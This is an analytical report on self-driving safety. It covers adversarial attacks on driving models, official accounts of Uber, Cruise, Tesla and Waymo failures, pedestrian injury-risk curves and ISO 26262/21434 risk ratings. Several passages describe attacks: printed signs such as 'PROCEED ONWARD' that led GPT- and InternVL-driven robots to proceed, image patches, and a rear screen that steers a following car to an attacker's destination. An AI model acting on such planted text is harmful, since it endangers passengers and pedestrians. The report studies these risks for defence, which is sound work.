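Other tests confirm that the model fails without an attack. The developer's page for *SIMFORGE D1.5*, a smaller model derived from Alpamayo 1.5, reports that Alpamayo 1.5 left the road in 15 of 94 AlpaSim scenes and had at-fault collisions in 8. The off-road rate is 16%, but with so few scenes the true rate could plausibly be from 10% to 25%. If an attacked car left the road in 20% of scenes, it would be wrong to attribute all of those failures to the attack.

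Changes unrelated to attacks can also shift the off-road rate. *FlashDrive* (2026), which presents a method for speeding up driving VLAs, reports that the rate over 100 clips fell from 41% to 32% after the change. Without careful controls, an attack that moved the rate by nine percentage points would be hard to distinguish from such effects.

Comparing totals can hide harm as well as exaggerate it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a car leaves the road in 12 of 50 clips without an attack and in 11 with one. The attack may have kept the car on the road in five of the original 12 clips and sent it off in four others, though the totals make it look harmless. Researchers can find those four only by comparing the same clips with and without the attack. Because simulations involve some randomness, researchers also need several runs without the attack to learn how often a clip changes from safe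 to unsafe by chance.

Driving systems other than VLAs can also behave unsafely without an attack. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) reports that OpenPilot controlled its speed unsafely and aggressively even in normal conditions. The effect of an attack is clearer in *Off the Rails* (2026), which tested simulated printed patches on an end-to-end planner called DiffusionDrive. The patches increased the share of cases in which the car came dangerously close in time to a collision by about 18 percentage points, from 4.9% to 22.8%.

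### From simulators to real cars

None of the three main studies tested an attack on a real car. Sahu and colleagues blurred images in software, whereas a real attacker would have to direct sound at a moving camera. AFM takes 6.7 seconds to alter one frame, which is far too slow for live video. Zeng and colleagues propose altering only a few critical frames or printing the pattern on roadside objects, but a printed patch cannot change the whole image, which AFM did in the simulator. An attacker would need access to the car's language interface to corrupt Alpamayo's text.

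Simulated images also become less reliable when the car leaves its expected path. According to *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), AlpaSim reconstructs recorded drives in 3D and generates new camera views when the car deviates from the recording. Imperfect images may therefore cause some of the strange driving after an error. In the paper's tests, the simulation stops at the first close encounter or departure from the road, so it does not show what the car would have hit next.

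Real cars may have safeguards that the models alone lack. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026) describes Alpamayo as a platform for building self-driving cars, and it now includes a newer model, Alpamayo 2 Super. Developers can add other systems around such a model. A team in an AlpaSim competition found that most of its at-fault collisions were with slow or stationary vehicles ahead. It added a separate detector that applies the brakes when the VLA fails to slow down (*GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026)). The detector also restores a detection result that engineers can check.

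Physical tests have so far used small vehicles. In *CHAI* (2025), researchers placed one robotic vehicle in front of another and put up printed signs with messages such as "PROCEED ONWARD". With a sign beside the vehicles, the attack succeeded 92.5% of the time when a GPT model was driving and about 42% of the time when InternVL was. In one case, GPT's output identified the obstacle and a possible collision but still gave the command to proceed, an error that a test of object detection alone would miss.

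Sun and colleagues used a screen on the back of a car to lead the vehicle behind it to a destination of the attacker's choice. A rear-facing camera tracked the following vehicle, and the system changed the picture on the screen to correct that vehicle's course. The attack worked on 34 of 39 simulated routes, and the researchers also demonstrated it on a small physical car. The attack is designed to keep the targeted vehicle obeying traffic rules, so a perfect attack would cause no collisions or departures from the road. It could still cause severe harm, for example by taking a robotaxi passenger to a place where someone is waiting to rob them.

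## What failures on public roads show

Cars controlled by driving software have killed and seriously injured people on public roads without any adversarial attack. In several of these cases, the sensors detected the person or object in good time, and the harm came from how the software interpreted the data or what it did next.

In a perception error, the car misreads its surroundings, as when a detector misses a sign. In a planning error, the car perceives its surroundings correctly but takes the wrong action, as when it recognises a school bus and then drives past it. A better detector would not fix a planning error.

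### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 45 mph, with a human operator in the driver's seat to supervise. The table uses the car's data, as given in the US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

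| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No predicted path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
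| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's way; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the software suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alert sounds and the software plans a gentle slowdown |

The car first detected the woman from about 110 metres away. At the software's maximum braking rate of 7 m/s², it needed only about 29 metres to stop. But each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily across the road. The software treated unknown objects as stationary and generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would continue along its lane. Its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and it never classified her as a pedestrian.

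A test that checked only whether the detector had found something at her position would have recorded a success for most of those 5.6 seconds.

When the software finally predicted a collision, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to keep false positives from making the car brake or swerve violently. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert, slow the car gently and rely on the operator. Uber had also disabled the automatic emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car.

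With 1.2 seconds left, the software could not have prevented the crash within its braking limits, but it could have made the crash less severe. Braking immediately at 7 m/s² would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 18 mph. But the software also limited how quickly braking could build up, so the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph. The failure to predict her path therefore mattered more than the one-second delay.

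NTSB investigators concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. She had been looking down, towards where she kept her phone, for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The investigators listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, and to brake as hard as possible even when braking cannot prevent a crash.

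### San Francisco, 2023

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors company. The engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that the car had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the other vehicle before it hit her, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

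*How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian* recounts perception errors that came after the impact. The car ran over the woman with one wheel and stopped. Its software had classified the frontal impact as a side collision, so instead of staying there, the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at 7.7 mph.

Two other errors contributed. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports Exponent's finding that the software did not register that the car was already in the lane next to the kerb. The woman's feet and lower legs remained visible to a side camera, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify or track her.

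Pulling over was the wrong plan mainly because the car had mistaken the crash for a minor side collision, after which pulling over is reasonable. But the car had tracked a pedestrian until the moment of impact, and a planning rule to stay put whenever a tracked person disappears in a collision would probably have prevented the dragging.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. Cruise acknowledges that one of the DMV's stated reasons was the company's failure to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Koopman (2024), a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, notes that many Cruise leaders lost their jobs and the company then cut its workforce by 24%.

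### Tesla's system in poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system needs a driver's supervision. In 2021 the company began switching from cameras and radar to cameras alone. It also added software meant to recognise when glare, fog or dust has degraded the cameras' view and warn the driver.

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating whether this warning software fails. It opened a preliminary evaluation of about 2.4 million vehicles in October 2024. In March 2026 it moved to an engineering analysis, a more advanced stage, covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). The agency has linked nine crashes to the problem, one of them fatal.

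In several of these crashes, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, according to Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*. The alleged defect is therefore a second perception error, in which the warning software fails to detect that the cameras are performing poorly. Tesla's analysis indicated that an update to the warning software might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA was examining six more crashes for a possible connection.

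The investigation was still open on July 2, 2026, when NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) still described the defect as alleged. The agency asked Tesla how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility and how much longer it takes to alert the driver. It also asked for the material behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to the limits of relying on cameras.

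Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles do not give a crash rate, because many owners may rarely use FSD, and fewer still use it in fog. The agency has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode. That would help, but mileage in poor visibility would be more useful.

### Waymo and school buses

In the United States, drivers generally must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses, then drove past while the signals were still on.

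Waymo explained the cause in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software included a feature meant to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release in August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour, and afterwards it sometimes calculated that a waiting Waymo was in the way of the school bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car on. The cars had responded correctly to the bus at first, so this was a prediction and planning error. Waymo knew of 12 police citations and no collisions. It updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by November 17, 2025.

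The violations continued. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo in Austin, Texas, was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children. It then sent a remote assistant a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus, according to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The query suggests that the software's reading of the signals was uncertain, but the assistant made the decisive error, so a software fix for the original fault would not necessarily have prevented the violation.

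Federal investigators are also examining a March 25 case described in Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. On November 9, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had solved the problem. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had completed the fix. Waymo responded that it had received no citations since March. Austin's school district had documented 19 violations, including one in which a car moved off while a student was crossing.

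Another planning question is whether a car is going slowly enough to stop for a child it cannot yet see. In January 2026, a child ran out between two stopped vehicles near a school in Santa Monica, California, and a Waymo that had been travelling at 17 mph braked but hit her. According to NHTSA, Waymo reported minor injuries. The agency is investigating whether the car was cautious enough for a school drop-off. Under hard braking, a car needs about 5 metres to stop from 17 mph but less than 2 from 10 mph, so it can detect a child as soon as she appears and still be going too fast to stop in time.

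### Waymo and closed freeway lanes

In April 2026, Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times, five of them on the same day. On May 18, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo's recall filing for 3,871 vehicles, attributes the Phoenix cases to a failure to recognise the signs, which is a perception error. For the Bay Area, it gives the possible causes as failing to recognise the construction zone "and/or" giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, so it does not establish how many of the seven cars made a perception error and how many a planning error. The remedy addressed both kinds of error, and the cars began returning to freeways on June 25.

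On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101. The next day, another tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic in San Francisco. On November 11, California's DMV called Waymo's driverless cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them from the state's freeways. It will lift the restriction only when Waymo shows that its corrections work, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo reported no injuries or collisions in the construction zone incidents, and also suspended freeway service in other states.

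On November 19, Waymo filed two more recalls. One covers cars that enter closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the remedy when it announced the recall, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports eight such incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9.

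The other recall follows a crash on May 8 at a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. A Waymo stopped at an officer's signal, but passing vehicles then blocked its view of the officer. The car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. It had detected the instruction but did not keep acting on it, as happens when a tracker drops a stop sign too soon. Waymo completed a software update for this problem in early November.

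### What the 82% figure leaves out

Waymo calculates that its driverless cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The comparison covers more than 270 million miles in five metropolitan areas through June 2026. The difference is 841 crashes, which implies about 185 injury crashes instead of about 1,026. Waymo also calculates a 95% reduction in crashes causing serious injury or death.

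Independent research supports a large reduction in crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group, found that Waymo's driverless cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over about 50 million miles, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. Crashes serious enough for a person to report to the police were 68% less common overall. They were 76% less common in Phoenix and 35% less common in San Francisco, but 4% more common in Austin, where the sample was small.

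A low average is compatible with a very high risk in a rare situation. Suppose, with invented figures, that a driverless car has 84% fewer injury crashes than a human on 99.9% of its miles, but 20 times as many on the other 0.1%, which it drives near roadworks. If the human rate is 1 everywhere, the car's average rate is:

0.999 × 0.16 + 0.001 × 20 = 0.18

The car still has 82% fewer injury crashes overall, but someone who works on the road every night faces the risk in the second term.

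The school bus failures also look rare per mile. NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week in autumn 2025, and the 12 citations came over about seven weeks, or roughly one for every 1.2 million miles. But a car can pass a stopped school bus illegally only when it meets one, so a more useful measure would be the share of these encounters in which the car drove past, compared with the share for human drivers.

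Crash rates also leave out dangerous errors that injure no one. None of the construction zone incidents in Waymo's June recall appears to have caused a collision, so they do not count toward an injury-crash rate. *Data*, a news report on Waymo's record in Phoenix, found no incidents related to freeway construction there in the federal crash data, although the recall filing lists six entries into closed zones. Waymo also bases its human benchmarks on surface streets, so comparing its cars with those benchmarks does not show how they perform on freeways.

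Cars that run the same software can also repeat an error in a way human drivers seldom do. Seven Waymos entered closed lanes on the same day. When NHTSA began its school bus inquiry after an incident in Atlanta, it inferred from the fleet's weekly mileage that similar incidents had probably already happened. But one good update can also fix an error in every car within days. An average over several years combines many software versions, so it may not describe the current one. The school bus fault, for example, first appeared with a single release.

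Phil Koopman argues that companies can use aggregate safety figures to promote themselves and play down unusual failures, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). The warning is fair, but Waymo's cars have still avoided hundreds of injury crashes. The average is good evidence that they injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do on the streets it covers, but poor evidence that they are safe around a road crew or a school bus.

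Total harm also depends on fleet size. In Los Angeles, accidents involving Waymo cars tripled in 2025 as the company put more cars on the road, even though its crash rate per million miles was falling, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article "California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways" (2026).

### Deliberate attacks and the public record

The official accounts of the Uber, Cruise, Tesla and Waymo failures do not attribute any of them to a deliberately altered sign, object or sensor signal. These are only a few well-known cases, and investigators were explaining particular failures rather than searching crash records for tampering. Their findings therefore do not establish whether an adversarial example has ever injured anyone on a public road.

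Even a thorough search that found no such injury would be weak evidence that none had occurred, because investigators could easily overlook an attack. An attacker can peel off a sticker before anyone inspects the sign, and projected light or laser pulses leave nothing behind. The attack's effect may look like an ordinary missed detection in the car's data. Uber gave investigators a detailed record of what the sensors had detected in the Tempe crash, but few minor crashes are likely to receive that much attention.

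Some attacks would never enter the crash data. According to Infobae, the federal reporting order defines a crash as physical contact with a vehicle, person or property. If an altered stop sign makes a car drive through an empty junction, there is no crash to report. The public record also depends on what companies disclose, and Cruise's disclosures were one of the DMV's complaints against the company.

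A rough calculation shows how much the chance of recognising an attack matters. Suppose a search of all 270 million of Waymo's miles found no injury crash caused by an attack. When an event has not occurred in n miles, its true rate is probably below 3/n, the usual 95% limit. If investigators recognised every attack, the limit would be one such crash per 90 million miles. If they recognised only one attack in 20, it would be one per 4.5 million miles, so up to 60 of the roughly 185 injury crashes could have involved an attack without anyone knowing. Nothing suggests that the real number is anywhere near 60, but a search that found no such crashes could not rule it out.

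The frequency of past attacks is a poor guide to the frequency of future ones, partly because the number of targets changes. Waymo has about 4,000 cars, so attackers have had few driverless targets in most places until now. More cars would give them more targets, and one successful method could work against many cars running the same software version.

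## Rating the severity of a driving failure

The severity of a pedestrian's injuries from a detection error depends largely on the car's speed at impact. Researchers have measured this relation in real crashes, so they can estimate the injury risk from a late detection with some confidence. Carmakers also have to rate failures that have not happened yet, and their standards sort these into a few broad classes. The classes suit accidental failures better than attacks, because an attacker can choose where a failure happens and use the same flaw against many cars.

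### From a late detection to an injury

A car travelling at 30 mph (13.4 m/s) that brakes at 6 m/s² needs 15 metres to stop. If it starts braking at a shorter distance d from a pedestrian, it hits them at this speed:

impact speed = √(v² − 2ad)

With 10 metres left to brake, the impact speed is √(180 − 120) = 7.7 m/s, or about 17 mph. The car covers the lost 5 metres of braking distance in 0.37 seconds, so a delay of seven or eight camera frames at 20 frames per second is enough to turn a safe stop into a collision.

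Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, give formulas that convert impact speed into injury risk. For a pedestrian and vehicle that are average for their sample, the risk of death at s km/h is:

P(death) = 1 / (1 + e^(3.28 − 0.123 × (s − 42.79)))

The number 42.79 is the average impact speed in the sample. The formula gives 0.6% at 17 mph (27.4 km/h) and 7% at 30 mph (48.3 km/h). Similar formulas cover moderate or worse injuries, such as a concussion, and serious or worse injuries, such as a broken bone that pierces the skin.

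| Distance at which a car at 30 mph starts to brake | Impact speed | Moderate injury or worse | Serious injury or worse | Death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m | No impact | – | – | – |
| 12 m | 13 mph | 24% | 8% | 0.3% |
| 10 m | 17 mph | 36% | 13% | 0.6% |
| 5 m | 24 mph | 58% | 30% | 2% |
| Never brakes | 30 mph | 76% | 51% | 7% |

Braking from 10 metres away cuts the risk of death by a factor of about 12, but the pedestrian still has more than a one-in-three chance of at least a moderate injury. A test that only counts collisions would rate the last four rows as equally severe.

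A small difference in speed changes the risk of death more when the car is going faster. Uber's test car hit the woman in Tempe at 39 mph, where the formula gives a 30% risk of death. If the software had not suppressed braking, the car would probably have hit her at 35 mph, where the risk is 17%.

### How far to trust the curve

Monfort and Mueller studied 202 crashes in which the front of a vehicle hit a pedestrian aged 16 or over. Most happened in Michigan between 2015 and 2022, and the rest in California, New Jersey and Texas in 2022. Investigators estimated the impact speeds from evidence such as data from vehicle recorders and the distance the pedestrian was thrown.

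Crash databases overrepresent severe injuries because people often don't report minor collisions. The Michigan database also oversampled severe crashes by design. Monfort and Mueller corrected for this by weighting each crash based on national injury figures. Without the weights, the curve would overstate the risk at every speed.

The estimates are imprecise because there were so few crashes. Each extra km/h multiplies the odds of death by 1.13 (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.20). An increase from 17 to 30 mph therefore multiplies the odds by about 13, with a range of about 6 to 45.

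An older American study, *Impact Speed and a Pedestrian's Risk of Severe Injury or Death* (Tefft, 2011), estimated a 20% risk of death at 30 mph, nearly three times the newer figure. It used data on 422 pedestrians hit between 1994 and 1998. At 48 mph, both studies' curves give a risk of about 75%. Monfort and Mueller had expected today's larger vehicles to produce higher risks. They suggest that the older sample may have shown higher risks because it included more pickups, as well as cargo vans and other large vehicles that theirs left out.

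A pedestrian's risk of serious injury depends heavily on the type of vehicle. As impact speed rises from 15 to 35 mph, the risk goes from 9% to 52% for a car of median height, but from 11% to 91% for a median pickup, according to IIHS's *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* (2024). Risk also rises with age. Tefft found that a 70-year-old hit by a car at 25 mph faces about the same risk as a 30-year-old hit at 35 mph.

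Neither curve covers young children. Tefft excluded everyone under 15 because only five of them had died, too few to analyse. The curves are therefore least useful for failures near schools, such as driving past a stopped school bus.

### Severity, exposure and controllability

ISO 26262 is the main international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles. Analysts who follow it pair a hazard, such as a car failing to stop, with a driving situation, such as a busy junction. They then rate the combination on three scales:

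| Scale | What it rates | Lowest class | Highest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity, S0–S3 | How badly people could be hurt | No injuries | Life-threatening injuries with uncertain survival, or death |
| Exposure, E0–E4 | How often cars are in this situation | So rare as to be "incredible" | High probability |
| Controllability, C0–C3 | Whether the driver could avoid the harm | Controllable in general | Difficult or impossible to control |

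Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* describes these classes. The severity classes refer to the Abbreviated Injury Scale, according to the consultancy Kugler Maag. Monfort and Mueller used the same scale, so their curve can inform a severity rating. An analyst might defend S2 for the 17 mph impact above and S3 for the 30 mph one, although the standard does not require a separate rating for every speed.

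Exposure measures how often cars are in a given situation, not how often the detector fails. Approaching a stop sign at a busy junction has the same exposure rating whether the detector misses one sign in a hundred or one in a million.

The three ratings determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A to D. A higher level requires more rigorous work to prevent the failure. The grid in Jama Software's *What Is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL)?* amounts to adding the three class numbers:

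| S + E + C | Result |
|---|---|
| 10 | ASIL D |
| 9 | ASIL C |
| 8 | ASIL B |
| 7 | ASIL A |
| 6 or less | Ordinary quality management |

The standard requires no further work on an event rated zero on any scale. The scales count equally, so a rare event that could kill someone (S3, E2, C3) gets the same ASIL B rating as a common one that could cause only lesser injuries (S1, E4, C3).

### A missed stop sign, with and without a driver

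Suppose that a car approaches a junction at 30 mph and misses the stop sign. It could kill a pedestrian or someone in a crossing vehicle, so S3 is a reasonable severity rating. Exposure is E4 if the car often meets stop signs with cross traffic, or E3 if it meets them less often. Only controllability depends on who is driving:

| Who can stop the car | Controllability | ASIL with E4 | ASIL with E3 |
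|---|---|---|---|
| An attentive driver who can easily brake in time | C1 | B | A |
| An attentive driver who may notice the error late | C2 | C | B |
| Nobody | C3 | D | C |

The model and its error are the same in all three rows. C2 seems more realistic than C1 for a car that normally stops by itself, because the driver has to notice that it is not slowing down.

*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains that controllability refers to an average driver in a suitable condition. A driver looking at a phone does not fit that description, so the lower ratings depend on drivers paying attention. The paper rates controllability at C3 for most hazards in cars at automation Level 3 or higher. In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) also choose C3 for errors caused by adversarial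 examples, because a Level 4 car has no driver to take over.

Once every hazard is rated C3 for controllability, the rating no longer shows whether the car can recover from a failure. A missed sign on an open road, where lidar would detect crossing traffic early, gets the same rating as one at a blind junction. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes controllability as potentially problematic for vehicles with nobody on board.

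### Failures without a broken part

ISO 26262 deals with hazards caused by malfunctions, meaning failures or behaviour the designers did not intend. Koopman and Widen argue that this approach assumes a system is safe if it does exactly what its designers intended. Their example is a driving system programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. The manufacturer had to recall it as unsafe, although it worked as designed.

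A detector that misses a sign covered in stickers may also be working as built. ISO 21448 covers such cases as "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. It distinguishes weaknesses caused by an incomplete specification, as when Uber's software made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk, from those caused by a technical limitation, such as a detector's inability to recognise a partly covered sign. A triggering condition, here the stickers, turns the weakness into dangerous behaviour.

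Developers who follow ISO 21448 look for unknown dangerous situations and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. This approach suits hazards such as leaves and snow, which occur regardless of the detector's weaknesses, but is less suited to an attacker, who searches for those weaknesses and needs to find only one that the developers missed.

ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, is the most comprehensive guidance on risks specific to machine learning, according to Pavlitska and colleagues. It recommends measures such as backup systems, robustness tests and more varied training data. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, explicitly mentions adversarial vulnerability and calls for developers to justify their safety claims. Koopman and Widen note that UL 4600 also counts property damage as a loss and strongly recommends adding up the risks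 from all hazards. ISO 26262, by contrast, does not explicitly require developers to calculate this total risk.

### Rating an attack

Carmakers assess deliberate attacks under ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles. Analysts rate an attack's impact on safety, finances, operation and privacy as negligible, moderate, major or severe. According to *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026), the criteria for these ratings derive from ISO 26262. Analysts also rate the attack's feasibility from very low to high, then combine the impact and feasibility ratings into a risk value from 1 to 5.

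The standard offers three example methods for rating feasibility without prescribing one. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, show that two of them rate every attack needing physical access as very low. In the simplest, physical access leads directly to that rating. The other multiplies four scores and counts any result up to 1.05 as very low, and a physical attack can reach at most 0.91.

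Breier and Hou studied attacks on a car's electronics, but the same limit would apply to a sticker on a stop sign if an analyst classed touching the sign as physical access. The sticker's risk value would then be only 2, even if its impact were severe.

The third method adds points for the attacker's time, expertise, knowledge, opportunity and equipment. A total of 0–13 means high feasibility, 14–19 medium, 20–24 low, and 25 or more very low. The ratings below are illustrative and apply the standard's example points to a sticker attack:

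| Factor | First attacker | Someone copying a published pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to six months: 17 | Up to a day: 0 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | None: 0 |
| Knowledge of the car | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Opportunity | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 24 (low feasibility) | 1 (high feasibility) |

Copying the attack takes much less work than inventing it, so for a severe impact the risk value rises from 3 to 5 in the example matrix that *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) describes, even though the car is no weaker than before. Breier and Hou point out that smart-card certifiers rate inventing and copying an attack separately, while ISO/SAE 21434 does not. The copied sticker deserves the higher rating only if it works on the car in question, and most older patterns did not work on the production cars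 that researchers tested.

Published ratings of sticker attacks also vary. *SoK: Security of the Image Processing Pipeline in Autonomous Vehicles* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024) rated 14 attacks that alter what a camera sees in the physical world. Six had a risk value of 1 or 2, including several that used stickers or printed images. Most of these could have a major or severe impact, but the attacker needed expert skills, special equipment or full knowledge of the model. The five attacks rated 4 or 5 used projectors, lasers or other light sources and needed no knowledge of the model.

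Pavlitska and colleagues rated a sticker that hides a vehicle from a detector as high risk, with medium feasibility. They acknowledge that they based their ratings on their own judgement, not incident data. Ratings also become outdated. For example, the DiffSign posters fooled two production cars despite being made without access to the cars' models, which weakens the case for treating printed attacks as low risk.

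### Current editions and UN rules

Carmakers still use the 2018 edition of ISO 26262. ISO lists Part 6 of a third edition as a draft open to comments from national standards bodies, and Part 8 reached the same stage in October 2026. DIN's *ISO/WD 26262-3* shows that a new version of Part 3, which contains the hazard ratings, is also being drafted.

ISO/SAE 21434 is still in its first edition, published in 2021. Krzeszewski (2025), in *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434*, expected work on the second edition to begin in 2026 and take at least three years, so it is unlikely to appear before 2029. Breier and Hou report that ISO/SAE PAS 8475, a companion document on the feasibility level a carmaker should aim for, was close to publication in October 2026.

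UN Regulation No. 155 gives cybersecurity ratings legal force. In countries that apply it, a manufacturer needs a cybersecurity management system and a risk assessment of the vehicle to get type approval, the official permission to sell a model.

The United States does not use this system. NHTSA can act when it finds a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety. Koopman and Widen write that the agency usually looks for a pattern of incidents, so an attack that researchers have demonstrated but nobody has used on the road may not lead to a recall.

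### An attacker chooses the place

An exposure rating assumes that a failure is no more likely in dangerous places than in safe ones. That can be roughly true of a random fault, but an attacker can choose to cause a failure at a blind junction or a school crossing.

Suppose, with invented figures, that one stop sign in 200 stands at a blind, busy junction. A car that runs the sign there has a 10% chance of a crash, compared with 0.1% elsewhere. If failures happen at random signs, the average chance of a crash is:

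0.005 × 10% + 0.995 × 0.1% = 0.15%

An attacker who always chooses a blind junction raises it to 10%, about 67 times as high. Analysts using ISO 26262 could give such junctions a low exposure rating because cars seldom encounter them, which would lower the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) for the places an attacker would prefer. For a deliberate attack, analysts should rate the harm at the location the attacker chooses.

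The location of an attack also affects how many cars are at risk. A random fault may affect one car once, while an altered sign can affect every vulnerable car that passes until someone removes it.

### One flaw in a whole fleet

An attacker can buy one car, or a spare part, and study it for as long as they like before attacking other cars that run the same model. Breier and Hou include this kind of attacker in their method and rate the attacker's opportunity as unlimited, because the attacker can study any unit of the same type.

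An average failure rate does not show whether failures are spread out or happen together. Imagine 1,000 cars, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of failing on any given day. If the failures are independent, about one car fails per day, and ten or more fail on the same day only about once in ten million days. If a shared trigger instead makes all the cars fail on the same day, once every 1,000 days on average, the average is still one failure per day, but a city has to deal with 1,000 failures at once.

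Failures that are harmless individually can be dangerous together. A robotaxi that stops for a phantom obstacle on a quiet street may deserve S0, which ends its assessment under ISO 26262. But hundreds of robotaxis stopped at once could block ambulances. Koopman and Widen describe mass strandings of robotaxis, including one attributed to a concert that overloaded the mobile network. By their count, San Francisco's fire department had reported 74 cases of robotaxis interfering with emergency crews, though none definitely led to an injury.

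ISO/SAE 21434 can account for this better, because analysts using it rate operational impact as well as safety impact. They still have to consider the whole fleet when they describe the damage. If they assess only one car, they may rate its temporary loss as moderate and miss the effect on the city.

Some attacks can spread through a fleet faster than others. Someone has to put up each sticker, but a signal or false data sent over a network could reach many cars at once. The total harm also depends on how quickly the company notices the problem and whether it can stop the cars safely while it prepares a software update.

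### A formula for the risk

The expected number of injuries from an attack is the product of five terms:

risk = attack frequency × chance of model error × chance of system failure × chance of crash × severity

Each chance assumes the previous step has happened. For a stop sign, attack frequency is the number of times per year that a car meets an altered sign. System failure means the car runs the sign, and severity is the chance that a crash causes a given injury. For an accident rather than an attack, the frequency of the triggering condition, such as snow on a sign, replaces attack frequency.

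| Term | Available evidence |
|---|---|
| Attack frequency | Almost none; investigators seldom look for tampering |
| Model error | Many tests, but few on production cars, with widely varying results |
| System failure | Mostly simulations, with violation rates from 0% to 100% depending on the attack, speed and software |
| Crash | Very little for attacked cars; it depends on traffic, visibility and other sensors |
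| Severity | Real crash data for adult pedestrians |

Suppose that cars meet altered signs 1,000 times a year. The older sticker attacks fooled about 7% of the combinations tested on production cars, compared with an average of about 50% in the original papers. Take those as the low and high values for model error. As guesses, let the chance of system failure be between 10% and 100%, and the chance of a crash between 0.1% and 5%. The expected number of crashes is then:

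low: 1,000 × 0.07 × 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.007 per year

high: 1,000 × 0.5 × 1 × 0.05 = 25 per year

If every crash involves a car hitting a pedestrian at 30 mph, about half cause serious injury or death, which gives 0.004 to 13 such casualties a year. The high figure is more than 3,000 times the low one, even though both use the same attack frequency, the term with the least data. By comparison, estimates of the risk of death at 30 mph differ by only a factor of three.

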